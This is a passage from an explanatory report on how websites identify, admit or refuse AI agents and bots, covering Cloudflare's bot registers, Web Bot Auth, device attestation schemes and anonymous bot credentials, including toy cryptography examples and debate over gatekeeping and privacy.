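If all of this is true, registers protect established companies from competition, even if nobody designed them to.

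Cloudflare's share of web domains is good evidence of the intermediaries' reach.

Approval used to be harder to get. A January 2025 version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, because Cloudflare might not find a less active bot in its traffic samples. A new bot therefore had to build up that traffic before it could be verified. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, adds that Cloudflare delisted bots when their traffic went quiet and relisted them when it returned. He thought these practices protected Cloudflare's business, since careful vetting made its label valuable to paying customers. Cloudflare's current requirements no longer list a traffic minimum, and most applications now go through automatic checks. Getting approved now seems to take modest effort for a company with a working bot and someone to maintain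 its keys.

Whether a site refuses an unlisted agent seems to depend on which intermediary the site uses and how much attention the agent attracts. Chen and colleagues tested a made-up bot that wasn't on any register, and hardly any sites behind Cloudflare refused it, although Lee and Becker say that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. Many of these sites may have older or looser settings, and the bot may have escaped notice because it made few requests and resembled Chrome. Akamai's customers refused it much more often.

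Being on the register doesn't guarantee access. On pages with advertisements, Cloudflare's new defaults block both a Verified agent from OpenAI and an unlisted one from a start-up. This is bad for people who use agents, but it doesn't favour OpenAI over the start-up.

Open-source agents can be listed, as Goose was in Cloudflare's first group, but Goose comes from a large company that could deal with Cloudflare on its behalf. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop would have to apply for a listing or share the project's key. If users shared the key, one user's misuse could make them all lose access. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". Laxman reports how fast applications have grown, but not how many succeed or how small operators fare compared with large ones. Those figures would be the best test of whether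 small operators are left out.

Cloudflare's dealings with Google suggest that large companies also benefit from using the same crawler for search and AI training. Lee and Becker complained that small sites have to accept the training or risk disappearing from search, and that newer companies have an incentive to be evasive as they try to catch up. They announced that from 15 September, Cloudflare customers who blocked training would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot.

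Cloudflare then dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation and a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that a site's block on training now becomes a rule in robots.txt, which Bing plans to honour from early 2027. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, but under 1% refuse search crawlers. Many sites would therefore have lost search visitors they wanted if Googlebot had been blocked, which is a good reason to drop the plan. But a start-up that used one crawler for both search and training couldn't have made the same argument, because few sites would miss the visitors it sends.

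Ingram is also uneasy about leaving such decisions to one company, even one he considers well-intentioned. He recalls that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, cut off KiwiFarms, a forum Ingram describes as full of vicious trolls. Prince himself called the decision dangerous for a company in Cloudflare's position. Ingram thinks people may or may not agree with the next one. An agent's developer could face the same uncertainty about a delisting.

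### Why newcomers get less trust

Even without Cloudflare, newcomers would probably be at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick (2001) explained why in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, a game theory paper on online communities where anyone can get a new name for free. A person can cheat under one name and return under another, and loses nothing by it if people treat every newcomer well. Established members therefore have to make newcomers pay their dues, in Friedman and Resnick's terms, by treating them poorly for a while, so that changing names is no longer worthwhile.

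Suppose a scraper can gain $500 by abusing a site's trust before the site blocks it. If a new domain and key cost almost nothing and get full access immediately, the scraper can do this repeatedly. The site could instead give every new signer limited access for a month. If the lost access costs an operator $600, the abuse no longer pays. But an honest start-up also loses the $600, while Google, which sites have trusted for years, loses nothing.

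Friedman and Resnick proved that this burden on newcomers is hard to avoid. In their model, many players meet at random, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. No stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built a good record. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers at once, but it would exclude those who have little to gain from joining. In the example, a $600 registration fee would keep out a hobbyist whose agent saves him $50 a year.

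The model is simpler than the web. A real site can watch how an agent behaves, and can let it read public pages without letting it place orders, so it doesn't have to distrust newcomers completely. But the result still weakens Montes's proposal for portable chains of delegation that don't depend on any one company. Sites would still have reason to be cautious if a chain ended in an unknown name. An open system could change who sets the dues and how high they are, but it probably couldn't abolish them.

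A register can even reduce the disadvantage newcomers face if it makes identities harder to replace. Cloudflare's threat to remove all of an organisation's bots works only if the organisation can't easily return under another name. If Cloudflare checked applicants' legal identities, returning would be harder, and Cloudflare could trust new applicants sooner. But an operator that couldn't or didn't want to identify itself would be worse off.

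### Lists that anyone can publish

Signing spares small operators the cost of their own network addresses, which Nottingham describes as levelling the playing field for bots that don't control their infrastructure. This helps newcomers, but it doesn't add them to any register of approved agents.

Engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon have also proposed a format for registers that anyone could publish. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, define a register as a list of web addresses, one for each agent. A university's list of research crawlers might look like this:

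```
# Crawlers for academic research
https://climate-bot.example/agent-card
https://language-archive.example/agent-card
```

Each address leads to a card about an agent. The card can give the agent's name, a contact, its purpose, its expected request rate, and the parts of robots.txt it obeys. It can also say whether the agent acts on a user's request or crawls on its own. The site gets the agent's public keys from the card or from an address listed there.

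The university could put its list on any public file server. Cloudflare has published demonstration software for the Caddy web server that can use several registers at once, so a site could combine the university's list with one from a publishers' association. If a curator removes an agent, the register can notify sites, which then download the list again to confirm the removal. This could reduce the damage from a stolen key, because a site wouldn't have to wait for its saved copy of the key to expire.

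The agent's operator writes the card, so a scraper can claim any purpose, such as looking for cat pictures, to use Guerreiro and colleagues' example. A list's value therefore depends on how carefully its curator checks the agents. Good curation takes work, and sites may come to rely on a few well-known curators, just as they now rely on a few intermediaries. But a site that disagreed with one curator could switch lists without changing its hosting or security company.

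The format also allows private registers, which only authorised parties can read. A platform might want one to avoid revealing its customers. But if the platform shared the register only with large intermediaries, a site that ran its own server would have trouble recognising the agents listed in it.

Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* responds to the charge of gatekeeping by saying that the company's specifications are open and that it is "one option, not the whole stack". The specifications are open, since anyone can check a signature or publish a list, but the response is less convincing about the defaults. A small business that chose Cloudflare to avoid thinking about bots is unlikely to look for other registers, and in October 2025 Cloudflare was still working on letting customers use outside registers in its bot-management rules. The deterrent that Lee and Becker describe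 also depends on many sites following Cloudflare's list, because losing a place on one list would matter much less if sites chose among many.

### The dispute inside the IETF

In July 2025, before the Web Bot Auth group had a charter, companies including Cloudflare, Google, OpenAI and the BBC explained at a session why they wanted to authenticate bots. According to the automatic minutes, *webbotauth* (2025), participants worried that the work could lead to centralisation by pushing people towards a few services that do the checking for them. They also disagreed about whether the work should cover reputation systems. The charter later excluded rating bots' reputations, so under the standard, whoever runs a register will decide what it contains.

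In his April 2026 use-case draft, Nottingham found little controversy about protecting sites from excessive traffic or checking whether bots follow the rules. The main dispute is about letting sites admit or refuse particular bots. Opponents fear that a standard could lead to a web where every bot has to authenticate itself. That would make it harder for new bots to enter, which could push some markets towards centralisation.

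This prediction is about a web where most good bots sign their requests. The lenient treatment of Chen and colleagues' made-up bot is evidence against the claim that sites already refuse unlisted agents, but it doesn't show that sites will keep admitting them. As signing becomes more common, sites will have more reason to suspect bots that don't sign, and the intermediaries can change their defaults for many sites at once. The prediction seems plausible, but nobody has tested it yet.

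People at the IETF also disagree about whether sites should have this much control. Some think the growth of AI traffic justifies it, while others think it interferes with people's freedom to read pages as they like, for example with accessibility tools or their own agents. Bots can also keep powerful sites in check, as ProPublica's simulated shopper did with Amazon. Nottingham adds that some bots are more powerful than the sites they visit, so restricting bots doesn't always help the stronger side. For example, a local newspaper that blocks Googlebot risks far more than Google does.

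Nottingham takes no position on which uses the group should support, but he points out that some kinds of access control don't require a real-world identity. A site that keeps a list of approved companies has to know which company each bot belongs to, but a site that admits any bot that pays or has a third party's certification may not need to.

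## Device attestation: Web Environment Integrity and Private Access Tokens

A site can use a register to decide which companies' agents to trust, but a register doesn't help with a visitor that looks like an ordinary browser and names no company. The site could instead ask for device attestation, a signed statement about the visitor's phone or computer and the software on it. Either protected hardware in the device or the device's manufacturer signs the statement. Google proposed attestation for the web in 2023, under the name Web Environment Integrity, and withdrew it after protests. Apple had launched a similar scheme, Private Access Tokens, a year earlier with much less opposition.

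### How attestation differs from an operator's signature

Most modern phones and computers contain a protected system, often called a secure enclave, that their owners can't modify. EFF's *WEI?*, written in August 2023 against Google's proposal, explains how it can be used for attestation. In outline:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the protected hardware.
2. When the device starts, the hardware checks each layer of software as it loads, so it can detect an altered operating system.
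3. When a website asks about the device, the hardware signs a description of it. In some schemes the device maker's server checks this evidence and signs a verdict of its own.
4. The website checks the signature and decides whether it trusts the signer.

A device attestation is only useful if sites trust the company that signs it to judge devices, and in practice that company is usually Apple or Google. The attestation describes the device, and generally doesn't show who is using it or which company's agent is running on it. With Web Bot Auth, an operator signs its requests with a key it made itself, so a site knows whom to complain to.

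Attestation also stops the owner from giving a false description. Vivaldi got past blocks by copying Chrome's user-agent string, but it couldn't have copied a signature made with a key locked inside the hardware. The owner can still refuse to send the statement, but the site can then deny the owner access. EFF defends giving sites false information as a way for people to avoid discrimination over their choice of software. An agent's operator could make the same argument, though the site may have good reason to refuse the agent.

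### What Google proposed in 2023

In April 2023, Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023), in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, described how browsers could send attestations to websites. Suppose someone tries to buy concert tickets in Chrome on an Android phone:

1. The ticket shop's page asks for an attestation and supplies some text that identifies this request, such as `/buy?session=678`.
2. Chrome combines the text with the shop's domain, computes a short code from the result, and sends the code to the attester. This would usually be part of the phone's operating system.
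3. The attester signs a token containing the code and its verdict on the phone.
4. The shop's server checks the signature and the code, then decides what to do.

The code would tie the token to one request, so a thief who intercepted the token couldn't use it for another. The token would contain at least the attester's name, for example "Google Play", and a verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. The engineers ruled out including a unique device number, but hadn't decided whether to include the browser's identity or something that would let sites limit requests from one physical device.

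The proposal's intended uses included detecting fake engagement on social networks, cheating in games, and automated visits to advertisements. Sites already try to detect these by fingerprinting visitors, and Wiser and colleagues argued that a token with only a few possible values would reveal less. This is an advantage over recording every visitor's keystrokes, but nothing in the proposal would have stopped a site from requesting the token and fingerprinting the visitor as well.

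### Withholding the signal from some visitors

The engineers foresaw that sites might refuse anyone without a token. As a safeguard, they considered a holdback, in which the platform would act as if it did not support attestation for a small percentage of device-site pairs. A Google reply to critics, reposted in *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*, mentioned 5% or 10%.

Suppose 100,000 people visit the ticket shop, all with approved phones, and the holdback is 5%. If the shop refuses everyone without a token, it loses 5,000 potential customers. If 2,000 bots also visit without tokens, the shop has 7,000 visitors it can't verify, and 29% of them are bots. Without the holdback, all the visitors without tokens would be bots. The holdback protects people by making tokens less useful for deciding whom to block.

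In *Intent to Prototype*, Wiser (2023) announced plans to build the feature for Android first. He acknowledged this problem in the discussion that followed, writing that bad actors could hide in the holdback and that anti-fraud companies had already said the holdback would reduce the value of attestation. Sites could still have used the tokens to measure how much of their traffic was suspicious, but not to judge each visitor.

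EFF doubted that the holdback would protect people. It expected some sites to accept losing visitors, or to tell people to reset their browser data until they got a token. Google sells advertising, which gave it a reason to keep the holdback small.

Rick Byers, who worked on Chromium, asked what would happen to someone who built a new browser. "The whole history of browsers is about new browsers cloning established ones," he wrote. Under the proposal, attesters would have had to accept any browser that met certain baseline requirements. A new browser's maker would still have needed approval, but from a few attesters instead of every website.

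### The objections and Google's withdrawal

Mozilla opposed the proposal on principle, arguing that any browser that implements the common standards is part of the web, and that no single party should decide which devices and operating systems people may use there. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* expresses the same worry in its title.

Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chromium team, joined the discussion to urge his former colleagues to "retract this proposal". He predicted that publishers would start rejecting browsers that support extensions, since people use extensions to block advertisements. He also thought the security benefit would be small, because an attacker can use an approved device or pay people to do the work.

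Wiser and colleagues wrote that people could go on using extensions, and that even a modified browser could request a token. The token wouldn't have listed a person's extensions, so a site couldn't have used it to detect an ad blocker directly. But if the token had named the browser, a site could have admitted only browsers that didn't support extensions, such as Chrome on Android, as Palmer feared.

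Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and said it would remove the code from Chromium. According to 9to5Google, the Android team instead began testing a narrower version that would be available to web pages embedded in apps but not in browsers.

### Private Access Tokens: attester, issuer and site

Apple presented Private Access Tokens in 2022 as a way for people to avoid CAPTCHAs. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers from Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare had worked on the idea together. The tokens use Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people prove they have passed a check without revealing who they are.

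Suppose someone opens a newspaper's site in Safari on an iPhone, and the newspaper's bot filter is unsure about the visit:

1. The newspaper asks for a token from an issuer it trusts, such as Cloudflare or Fastly.
2. The iPhone prepares a token, disguises it mathematically, and sends it to Apple, the attester.
3. Apple checks that the iPhone is genuine and that its owner's iCloud account is in good standing. It can also limit how many tokens a device gets, which makes device farms less useful, according to Educated Guesswork.
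4. If the iPhone passes, Apple forwards the disguised token to the issuer, which signs it.
5. The iPhone removes the disguise and repeats its request to the newspaper with the signed token. HTTP Toolkit shows the header that carries it, which begins `Authorization: PrivateToken`.
6. The newspaper checks the signature with the issuer's public key.

| Part | Who plays it here | What it learns | What the token hides from it |
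|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Apple | The device and the account | The site being visited |
| Issuer | Cloudflare or Fastly | That Apple approved some device | Which device it was |
| Site | The newspaper | That the visitor's device passed | Which device it was, and whether it has visited before |

The token adds nothing that identifies the visitor, but the newspaper still sees the iPhone's network address and any cookies, so the visitor isn't necessarily anonymous.

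### How blind signing hides the device

Cloudflare can both issue a token and filter traffic for the site that receives it. If it could recognise the token, it could link the token's issuance to the visit to the site. Blind signing prevents this by having the issuer sign a number it can't read.

In an example with very small numbers, the issuer's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder as the signature. To check the signature, anyone can raise it to the power 3, divide by 33 and see whether the remainder is the original number.

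The iPhone wants a signature on the token 5. It picks a random blinding number, 2, and the parties do the following, with each arrow standing for the remainder after division by 33:

```
iPhone disguises the token:   5 × 2³ = 40      →  7
Issuer signs what it gets:    7⁷ = 823,543     →  28
iPhone removes the disguise:  28 ÷ 2           =  14
Newspaper checks:             14³ = 2,744      →  5
```

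The last step works because raising a number to the power 7 undoes raising it to the power 3 in this system. The issuer's signature on 2³ is therefore 2, which the iPhone can divide out.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the newspaper sees 5 and 14. If the iPhone had picked 4 as its blinding number, the same 7 would have hidden the token 13 instead of 5, so the issuer can't tell from the 7 which token it signed. The private key is easy to work out in this example, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can do the same with them.

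### Why Apple met less resistance

With Apple's tokens, how a website treats a visitor also depends on whether the visitor's device is approved. HTTP Toolkit considers the tokens fairly strong on privacy but thinks they share the core problem of Google's proposal.

Market share probably explains much of the difference in reaction. Thomas Claburn of The Register, quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), thought Apple's scheme less worrying because far fewer people use Safari than Chrome. A site that admitted only Apple's devices would lose most of its visitors, so everyone without one in effect served as a very large holdback. This protection would disappear if other platforms offered equivalent tokens.

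Apple also presented the token as a benefit for people who have one. On its developer page *Challenge*, it tells sites to make sure that clients without tokens can still get in. Sites don't have to follow this advice, but those that do will show these clients a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them.

Google's token would have told sites more, too. Wiser and colleagues rejected Apple's approach because sites couldn't report its mistakes. If an approved phone belonged to a fraudster, nobody could trace the token back to learn why the phone had passed. Google therefore wanted to be able to inspect a limited number of attestations while preventing large-scale tracking. This was a reasonable engineering aim, but people would have had to trust a company with a large advertising business to keep those inspections limited.

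### Google's phone check in 2026

Attestation has since returned to the web as a kind of CAPTCHA. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a challenge meant to "prove human presence" when a site suspects an agent of fraud. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list the challenge as a preview feature from 24 July 2026.

A computer displays a QR code, which the user scans with a phone. Android users then press a button to confirm. Google Cloud says the verification runs in a protected part of the phone's processor. If the user is already browsing on a phone, a button replaces the QR code. Android phones need a recent version of Google Play Services, the package of Google software that many alternative versions of Android leave out. iPhones also work.

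Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, treats the check as a return of the 2023 proposal. It is milder for now, since sites request it only during a challenge and Google offers a picture or audio puzzle as an alternative. But it also goes further in one way, because someone on a Linux computer may now have to find an approved phone, whereas the 2023 plan would have started with Android.

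The puzzles also let an agent pass the check without a phone if it can solve CAPTCHAs, as some agents could in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues. If Google removed the puzzles, the check would stop more agents but also shut out everyone without an approved phone. Google faced the same choice with the holdback.

Companies are also still adding support for Apple's tokens. OpenResty's *Private Access Tokens* describes a feature, added to its web gateway in version 26.9.1, that lets customers choose which issuers they trust.

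### A genuine device can have an agent at the controls

An attestation shows that a device is genuine, and perhaps that its software is unaltered, but not who or what is controlling it. Byers illustrated this in 2023 by imagining a fully attested device whose monitor, keyboard and mouse were connected to a bot that used AI to imitate a person. Agents that work inside a user's own browser don't need any extra equipment.

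| Visitor | Likely result of a device check | Is a person choosing the clicks? |
|---|---|---|
| Person using an ordinary iPhone | Passes | Yes |
| Agent controlling Safari on its user's Mac | Passes | No |
| Bot operator with a shelf of approved phones | Passes, until a rate limit stops it | No |
| Person using a phone with an unapproved system | Fails | Yes |
| Signed agent in its operator's data centre | Fails | No |

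Device attestation therefore does little about the agents that are hardest to recognise, and an agent whose operator has identified it honestly can still fail the check. A site can avoid this failure by checking signatures before attestation. Google's product supports Web Bot Auth and lets sites set rules for verified bots.

If Google's 2023 token had included the browser's identity, it could have settled part of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, because Comet couldn't have claimed to be Chrome in a signed statement. Amazon still wouldn't have known whether the customer or the assistant had clicked "buy". Claude for Chrome would have been harder to detect than Comet because it runs as an extension inside Chrome itself.

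The phone check provides somewhat better evidence that a person is present, since someone usually has to pick up the phone. But that person may approve their agent's actions without looking at them, and a machine can scan a code and press a button. Zhen's stated aim is to make automated fraud uneconomic, which is more realistic than making it impossible. Suppose a phone able to pass costs $30 and lasts a year. If Google lets it pass 50 checks a day, each check costs the bot's operator about 0.16 cents. At five a day, each costs about 1.6 cents. Neither price would deter someone reselling concert tickets, but the higher one would add about $16,000 to the cost of scraping a million pages that each required a check.

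The limit on each device thus matters more than the price of the phone. *Rate-Limited Token Issuance Protocol* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit how many tokens a client gets for a particular site while keeping the client anonymous. This suits sites where the concern is request volume, and it works the same way whether a person or an agent is using the device.

Google is also testing a check for a living person. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) describes a challenge that asks for webcam access and analyses video of the user's hand as they wave or make another gesture. This addresses whether a person is present, which device attestation leaves open, but people have to let a website film them, and those who can't make the gesture get the older puzzles. The challenge also can't show that the person waving is the one who will use the site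 afterwards.

### Attesting the agent's own software

A site might prefer a signed statement about the agent itself. The basic technology, called confidential computing, exists in data centres. Some processors from Intel and AMD, and some of Nvidia's AI chips, can run programs in protected memory and sign a report that includes a short code computed from the software's contents, called a measurement. Apple uses a related design for its Private Cloud Compute service, so that iPhones send data only to servers running software that Apple has published for inspection.

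An operator could combine this with signed web requests. The agent's program would create a private key inside the protected memory, and the processor would include the matching public key in its report. Any request signed with that key must have come from the measured program, unless someone has broken the hardware's protection. If the measurement also covered the AI model's file, a site could check which model was loaded.

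Web Bot Auth doesn't include such a report, and a site that received one would have trouble using it. A measurement is only a code, so the site needs someone else to say which program the code belongs to and whether that program behaves well. The code also changes with every update, and AI companies release updates often. The report wouldn't show what the user had asked for or what instructions the agent had picked up from a web page, so a shop could verify an agent's version and still receive an order for ten blenders when the user wanted one.

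The technique suits hosted agents best. An agent on someone's laptop would need the laptop's hardware to attest to everything that could control the browser. That would give the device's maker even more control over what the owner can run.

### People with unapproved devices

Phone apps already give some idea of what happens when services rely on attestation. Android apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone runs Google-certified software. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) describes drivers who could no longer control their cars through Volkswagen's app because their phones ran GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy and security. Volkswagen's support staff said that the app relied on "certified Android standards".

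The Android app for the European Union's digital identity wallet has a similar requirement. In February 2025, users asked its developers to remove the requirement, reporting that it shut out GrapheneOS, LineageOS (another alternative system), and older phones. People can't turn to a competing government for an official identity document the way they can turn to another shop.

These phones aren't necessarily less secure. EFF describes GrapheneOS and similar systems as more private and more secure than Google's version of Android. A check that fails them tests whether Google has approved the software, which is only a rough guide to its safety. Android Authority (2026) reports that GrapheneOS's developers accuse Google and Apple of using such checks to strengthen their control over apps and the web. The developers have an interest in the matter, but the Volkswagen case supports their claim that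 the checks have this effect, whether or not the two companies intend it.

EFF accepts that there is "arguably some truth" in the benefits Google claimed in 2023, but compares attestation to handcuffing every shopper to prevent shoplifting, which might lower prices but would burden every customer with the shop's problem. The comparison exaggerates the burden on most people, whose phones would pass without their noticing. Attestation mainly burdens the few who have chosen different software or can't afford a newer phone. A site loses little by refusing so few people, so market pressure alone is unlikely to protect them.

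## Anonymous credentials: proving good standing without a name

An anonymous credential is a cryptographic proof that its holder belongs to an approved group, without revealing which member it is. It reveals less than a signed request, which identifies the company that sent it, or a device attestation, which depends on a manufacturer's approval. Anonymous Bot Authentication (ABA), an IETF working document by Rescorla and Barnes from July 2026, proposes giving such credentials to AI agents and other bots.

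A site that knows every bot's name could shut out bots that serve the public. For example, government sites could block bots that track law enforcement, housing sites could block bots that look for discrimination, and shops could block bots that compare prices. With ABA, a site could limit how much each bot takes without learning whose bot it is.

### From the anchor to the website

Suppose a tenants' group runs an agent that checks whether a housing site shows the same flats to everyone:

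1. The group registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets operators. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a $100 payment.
2. The anchor gives the agent an endorsement, a signed file confirming that the group meets its policy.
3. When the agent first visits the housing site, it proves to the site's moderator that it has a valid endorsement, without showing the file. The moderator controls access, and can be the site itself or a service working with it.
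4. The moderator gives the agent a credential with a usage limit, such as 1,000 requests.
5. The agent spends part of the credential on each request and gets an updated one back, until nothing is left.

The roles come from an architecture that engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare designed for people's browsers as well as for bots (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*).

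The proof in step 3 takes a lot of computing, so the agent makes it once and then uses the credential, which takes less. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives measurements for the kind of credential ABA uses, with a limit of 1,000. Each use took about 2 milliseconds on the client and about 2 on the server, and added about 2 kilobytes of data. The agent also has to wait for the updated credential before making another request, which would slow down a large crawler.

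### Proving something without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple kind proves that someone knows a secret number. In this small example, the agent's secret is 7. Its public number is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

```
Agent picks a random number, 4, and sends:  2⁴ = 16            →  16
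Moderator sends a random challenge:         3
Agent answers:                              4 + (3 × 7) − 22   =  3
Moderator checks the answer:                2³ = 8             →  8
  against what the agent sent:              16 × 13³ = 35,152  →  8
```

The agent can subtract 22 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system. An impostor who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, so it would usually fail. The random 4 keeps the answer from giving away the 7. Anyone could find such a small secret by trial and error, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

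The public number 13 would identify the agent here, so ABA needs a more general kind of proof. The agent proves that it has a file with the anchor's valid signature, without revealing the file or its own identity.

The credential also uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the agent has enough requests left without revealing how many. In Cloudflare's example, someone with a balance of 12 writes it in binary as 1100 and hides the digits. They prove that each hidden digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits together make up the balance. Nobody can write a negative number this way, so the balance can't be below zero.

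A dishonest agent might try to use its endorsement repeatedly, collecting 1,000 requests each time. To prevent this, the proof includes a nullifier, a code that depends on a secret tied to the endorsement, the moderator's domain and the current period. With periods of one day, the codes might look like this:

```
secret + housing.example + 3 December  →  8f21...
secret + housing.example + 4 December  →  c07a...
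secret + shop.example    + 3 December  →  51be...
```

If the agent asks the housing site for a second credential on 3 December, it has to send 8f21 again, and the moderator refuses. The other codes look unrelated, so sites can't use them to follow the agent. But Rescorla and Barnes note that MoLE's version of the nullifier doesn't seem to include the moderator's identity. If it doesn't, the agent would send both sites the same code on the same day, and they could compare records to follow it.

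### One day at the housing site

In this invented example, an anchor has endorsed 500 operators, including the tenants' group. The housing site accepts the anchor and allows each member 1,000 requests a day. On 3 December its moderator sees the following:

| What the moderator sees | What it can work out |
|---|---|
| 120 different nullifiers | 120 members came |
| 38,000 requests with valid credentials | They averaged about 317 requests each |
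| No request for which the credential had run out | Nobody went over 1,000 |

The moderator can't tell which 120 members came, which requests came from the same member, or whether a member also came the day before. The members form an anonymity set, a group of clients the site can't tell apart. If only one member came that day, the moderator would know that all the requests came from the same operator, but not which of the 500.

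A member limited to 1,000 requests a day would need 200 days to copy all 200,000 of the site's listings, and the other members could carry on as usual. With a combined limit of 500,000 requests a day for the whole anchor, that member could have copied everything in a day.

Suppose another member stays within its limit but uses its requests to try stolen passwords. If the moderator is confident that a request is part of an attack, it can take the credential and not return an updated one. The member is then locked out only until midnight. On 4 December it has a new nullifier, so the moderator can't recognise it.

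A monthly period would make the lockout last longer. But if the moderator gave each member 30,000 requests at the start of the month, a scraper could use them all in one morning. The moderator could instead start each member with 1,000 and add more while the member behaves well, since the design lets the moderator change a hidden balance without seeing it.

An attacker's failed login also looks much like one from a person who has forgotten a password. Cloudflare notes that attacks may become visible only across many requests, which the moderator can't connect here. Cloudflare suggests reducing a credential's balance faster for suspicious requests. If each failed login used up 50 of the 1,000 credits, an attacker would run out after 20 failures, while someone who mistyped once would still have 950 credits.

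### Less reason to hide

A shop can't use the credential to single out one price-comparison agent, so to block that agent it would have to refuse all 500 members, including any that bring in customers. This anonymity reduces V in the earlier inequality, V > p × L, because an agent that can get in without giving its name gains less from giving a false one.

The protection depends on who the other members are. A shop loses nothing by refusing an anchor that endorses only price checkers, but if the anchor also endorses search crawlers, refusing it would shut those out too and hurt the shop. A newspaper that wants no AI agents at all can refuse every anchor that endorses them. Those agents would then have as much reason to disguise themselves as before, as would a member that has used up its 1,000 requests and wants more.

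Sites also have to agree to take part. A shop can still demand a signature with a name under ABA, and Amazon probably would, because it wants to be able to refuse Perplexity's assistant. Sites that mainly want to keep their servers from being overloaded give up much less by accepting anonymous members.

An agent in a user's own browser could instead carry the user's credential, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), which describes a related proposal called Private Access Control Tokens. The site would not have to give the agent more access than it gives the user, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. The site couldn't tell from the credential alone which of them was acting. Sites would therefore not have to recognise Comet or Claude for Chrome, unless they needed to know whether a person or an agent clicked.

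### Where the pressure moves

If sites can't choose among an anchor's members, the anchor's entry rules matter more. As with a register, strict rules would keep out hobbyists, but a $100 fee would be a minor expense for a commercial scraper. If the fee were yearly, a scraper making 365,000 requests a year to one site would pay about 0.03 cents per request, and it could use the same endorsement at other sites.

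The scraper could also acquire several endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues give the basic formula:

```
total access = X × E
```

where X is the number of requests that a malicious client can make with one credential before losing it, and E is the number of endorsements it has. With 50 endorsements, the scraper in the housing example could make 50,000 requests a day and copy all the listings in four days. Members can also pool their allowances if they use different sites. A rate limit is therefore only as good as the anchor's ability to stop one operator from registering 50 times.

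Anchors need to base their endorsements on something that Mozilla calls scarce, which means an attacker can't easily obtain it in large numbers. Mozilla suggests phone numbers, paid subscriptions and accounts in good standing as alternatives to approved hardware. A critical blog post, *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026), predicts that abusers will farm tokens from whoever issues them, and that issuers will respond by going back to hardware checks. This is plausible for anchors that accept accounts that are easy to obtain, but an anchor for bot operators can also check company records and deal with a few hundred applicants individually.

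The same post objects that archive crawlers, security researchers and alternative browsers have no relationship with an issuer. Mozilla answers that visitors without an endorsement could still use existing methods, such as a CAPTCHA or an account. That may work for a person with an unusual browser, but it is little help to an archive's crawler. A university or library association could act as an anchor for such crawlers, if enough sites accepted it.

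A site can also respond to abuse by refusing all endorsements from an anchor. If five of the 500 members misbehave, the other 495 lose access too. This gives the anchor a strong reason to vet its members, but also to turn away newcomers who might cause trouble. Members would also lose access if the anchor's key were stolen, because the thief could make unlimited endorsements and sites would have to stop accepting that anchor.

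ABA lets the site see which anchor endorsed a visitor, but it can also hide the anchor among several with equivalent rules. If four anchors with 500 members each shared a rule, the anonymity set would grow from 500 to 2,000. The site would then have to give all four the same limit, and would have trouble finding out which one was endorsing abusers. Mozilla suggests having clients send encrypted reports that several servers can add up without reading any individual one. A site could then learn that one anchor's members caused most of its abuse without learning which visits were theirs. Mozilla warns that without such totals, sites may accept only anchors they already trust, creating new gatekeepers. The MoLE architecture's section on this is still a placeholder.

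### What can still give a member away

The credential hides an agent's name, but other parts of the visit may reveal it. If ChatGPT's fetcher presents an anonymous credential from an address on OpenAI's published list, the site's operator can tell that the fetcher is OpenAI's. An agent on rented cloud machines is harder to identify, but its typing and mouse movements may still reveal which software it runs, as they did in the fingerprinting experiments. A shop that wanted to refuse one member could use these clues, but it would run a greater risk of refusing the wrong one.

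A dishonest anchor could also sign each member's endorsement with a different key, so that a site working with it could identify the member by checking which key the proof used. If the anchor is meant to be hidden, a site can narrow it down by showing different visitors different lists of accepted anchors. For example, a site that normally accepts eight anchors might show one visitor only four. If the visitor succeeds, the site knows that their anchor is one of those four. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that public records of keys, which everyone can compare, may help detect these attacks.

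Timing is harder to hide. If an agent uses a credential moments after getting it, the moderator can guess that the same agent did both. Schlesinger and colleagues note that a moderator could even delay issuing the credential to make the match more obvious. They also recommend that clients limit how often they answer questions about the hidden balance during a visit, because each yes-or-no answer can reveal one bit of information, and ten are enough to distinguish 1,024 possible balances.

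### Which harms need a name

ABA deliberately leaves out several features that sites might want. It doesn't support lists of individually approved or banned bots, except in limited forms, such as accepting or refusing an entire anchor. A site also can't audit one bot's behaviour. The moderator can detect a request for a page that robots.txt bars, but can't check whether a particular agent waited between requests.

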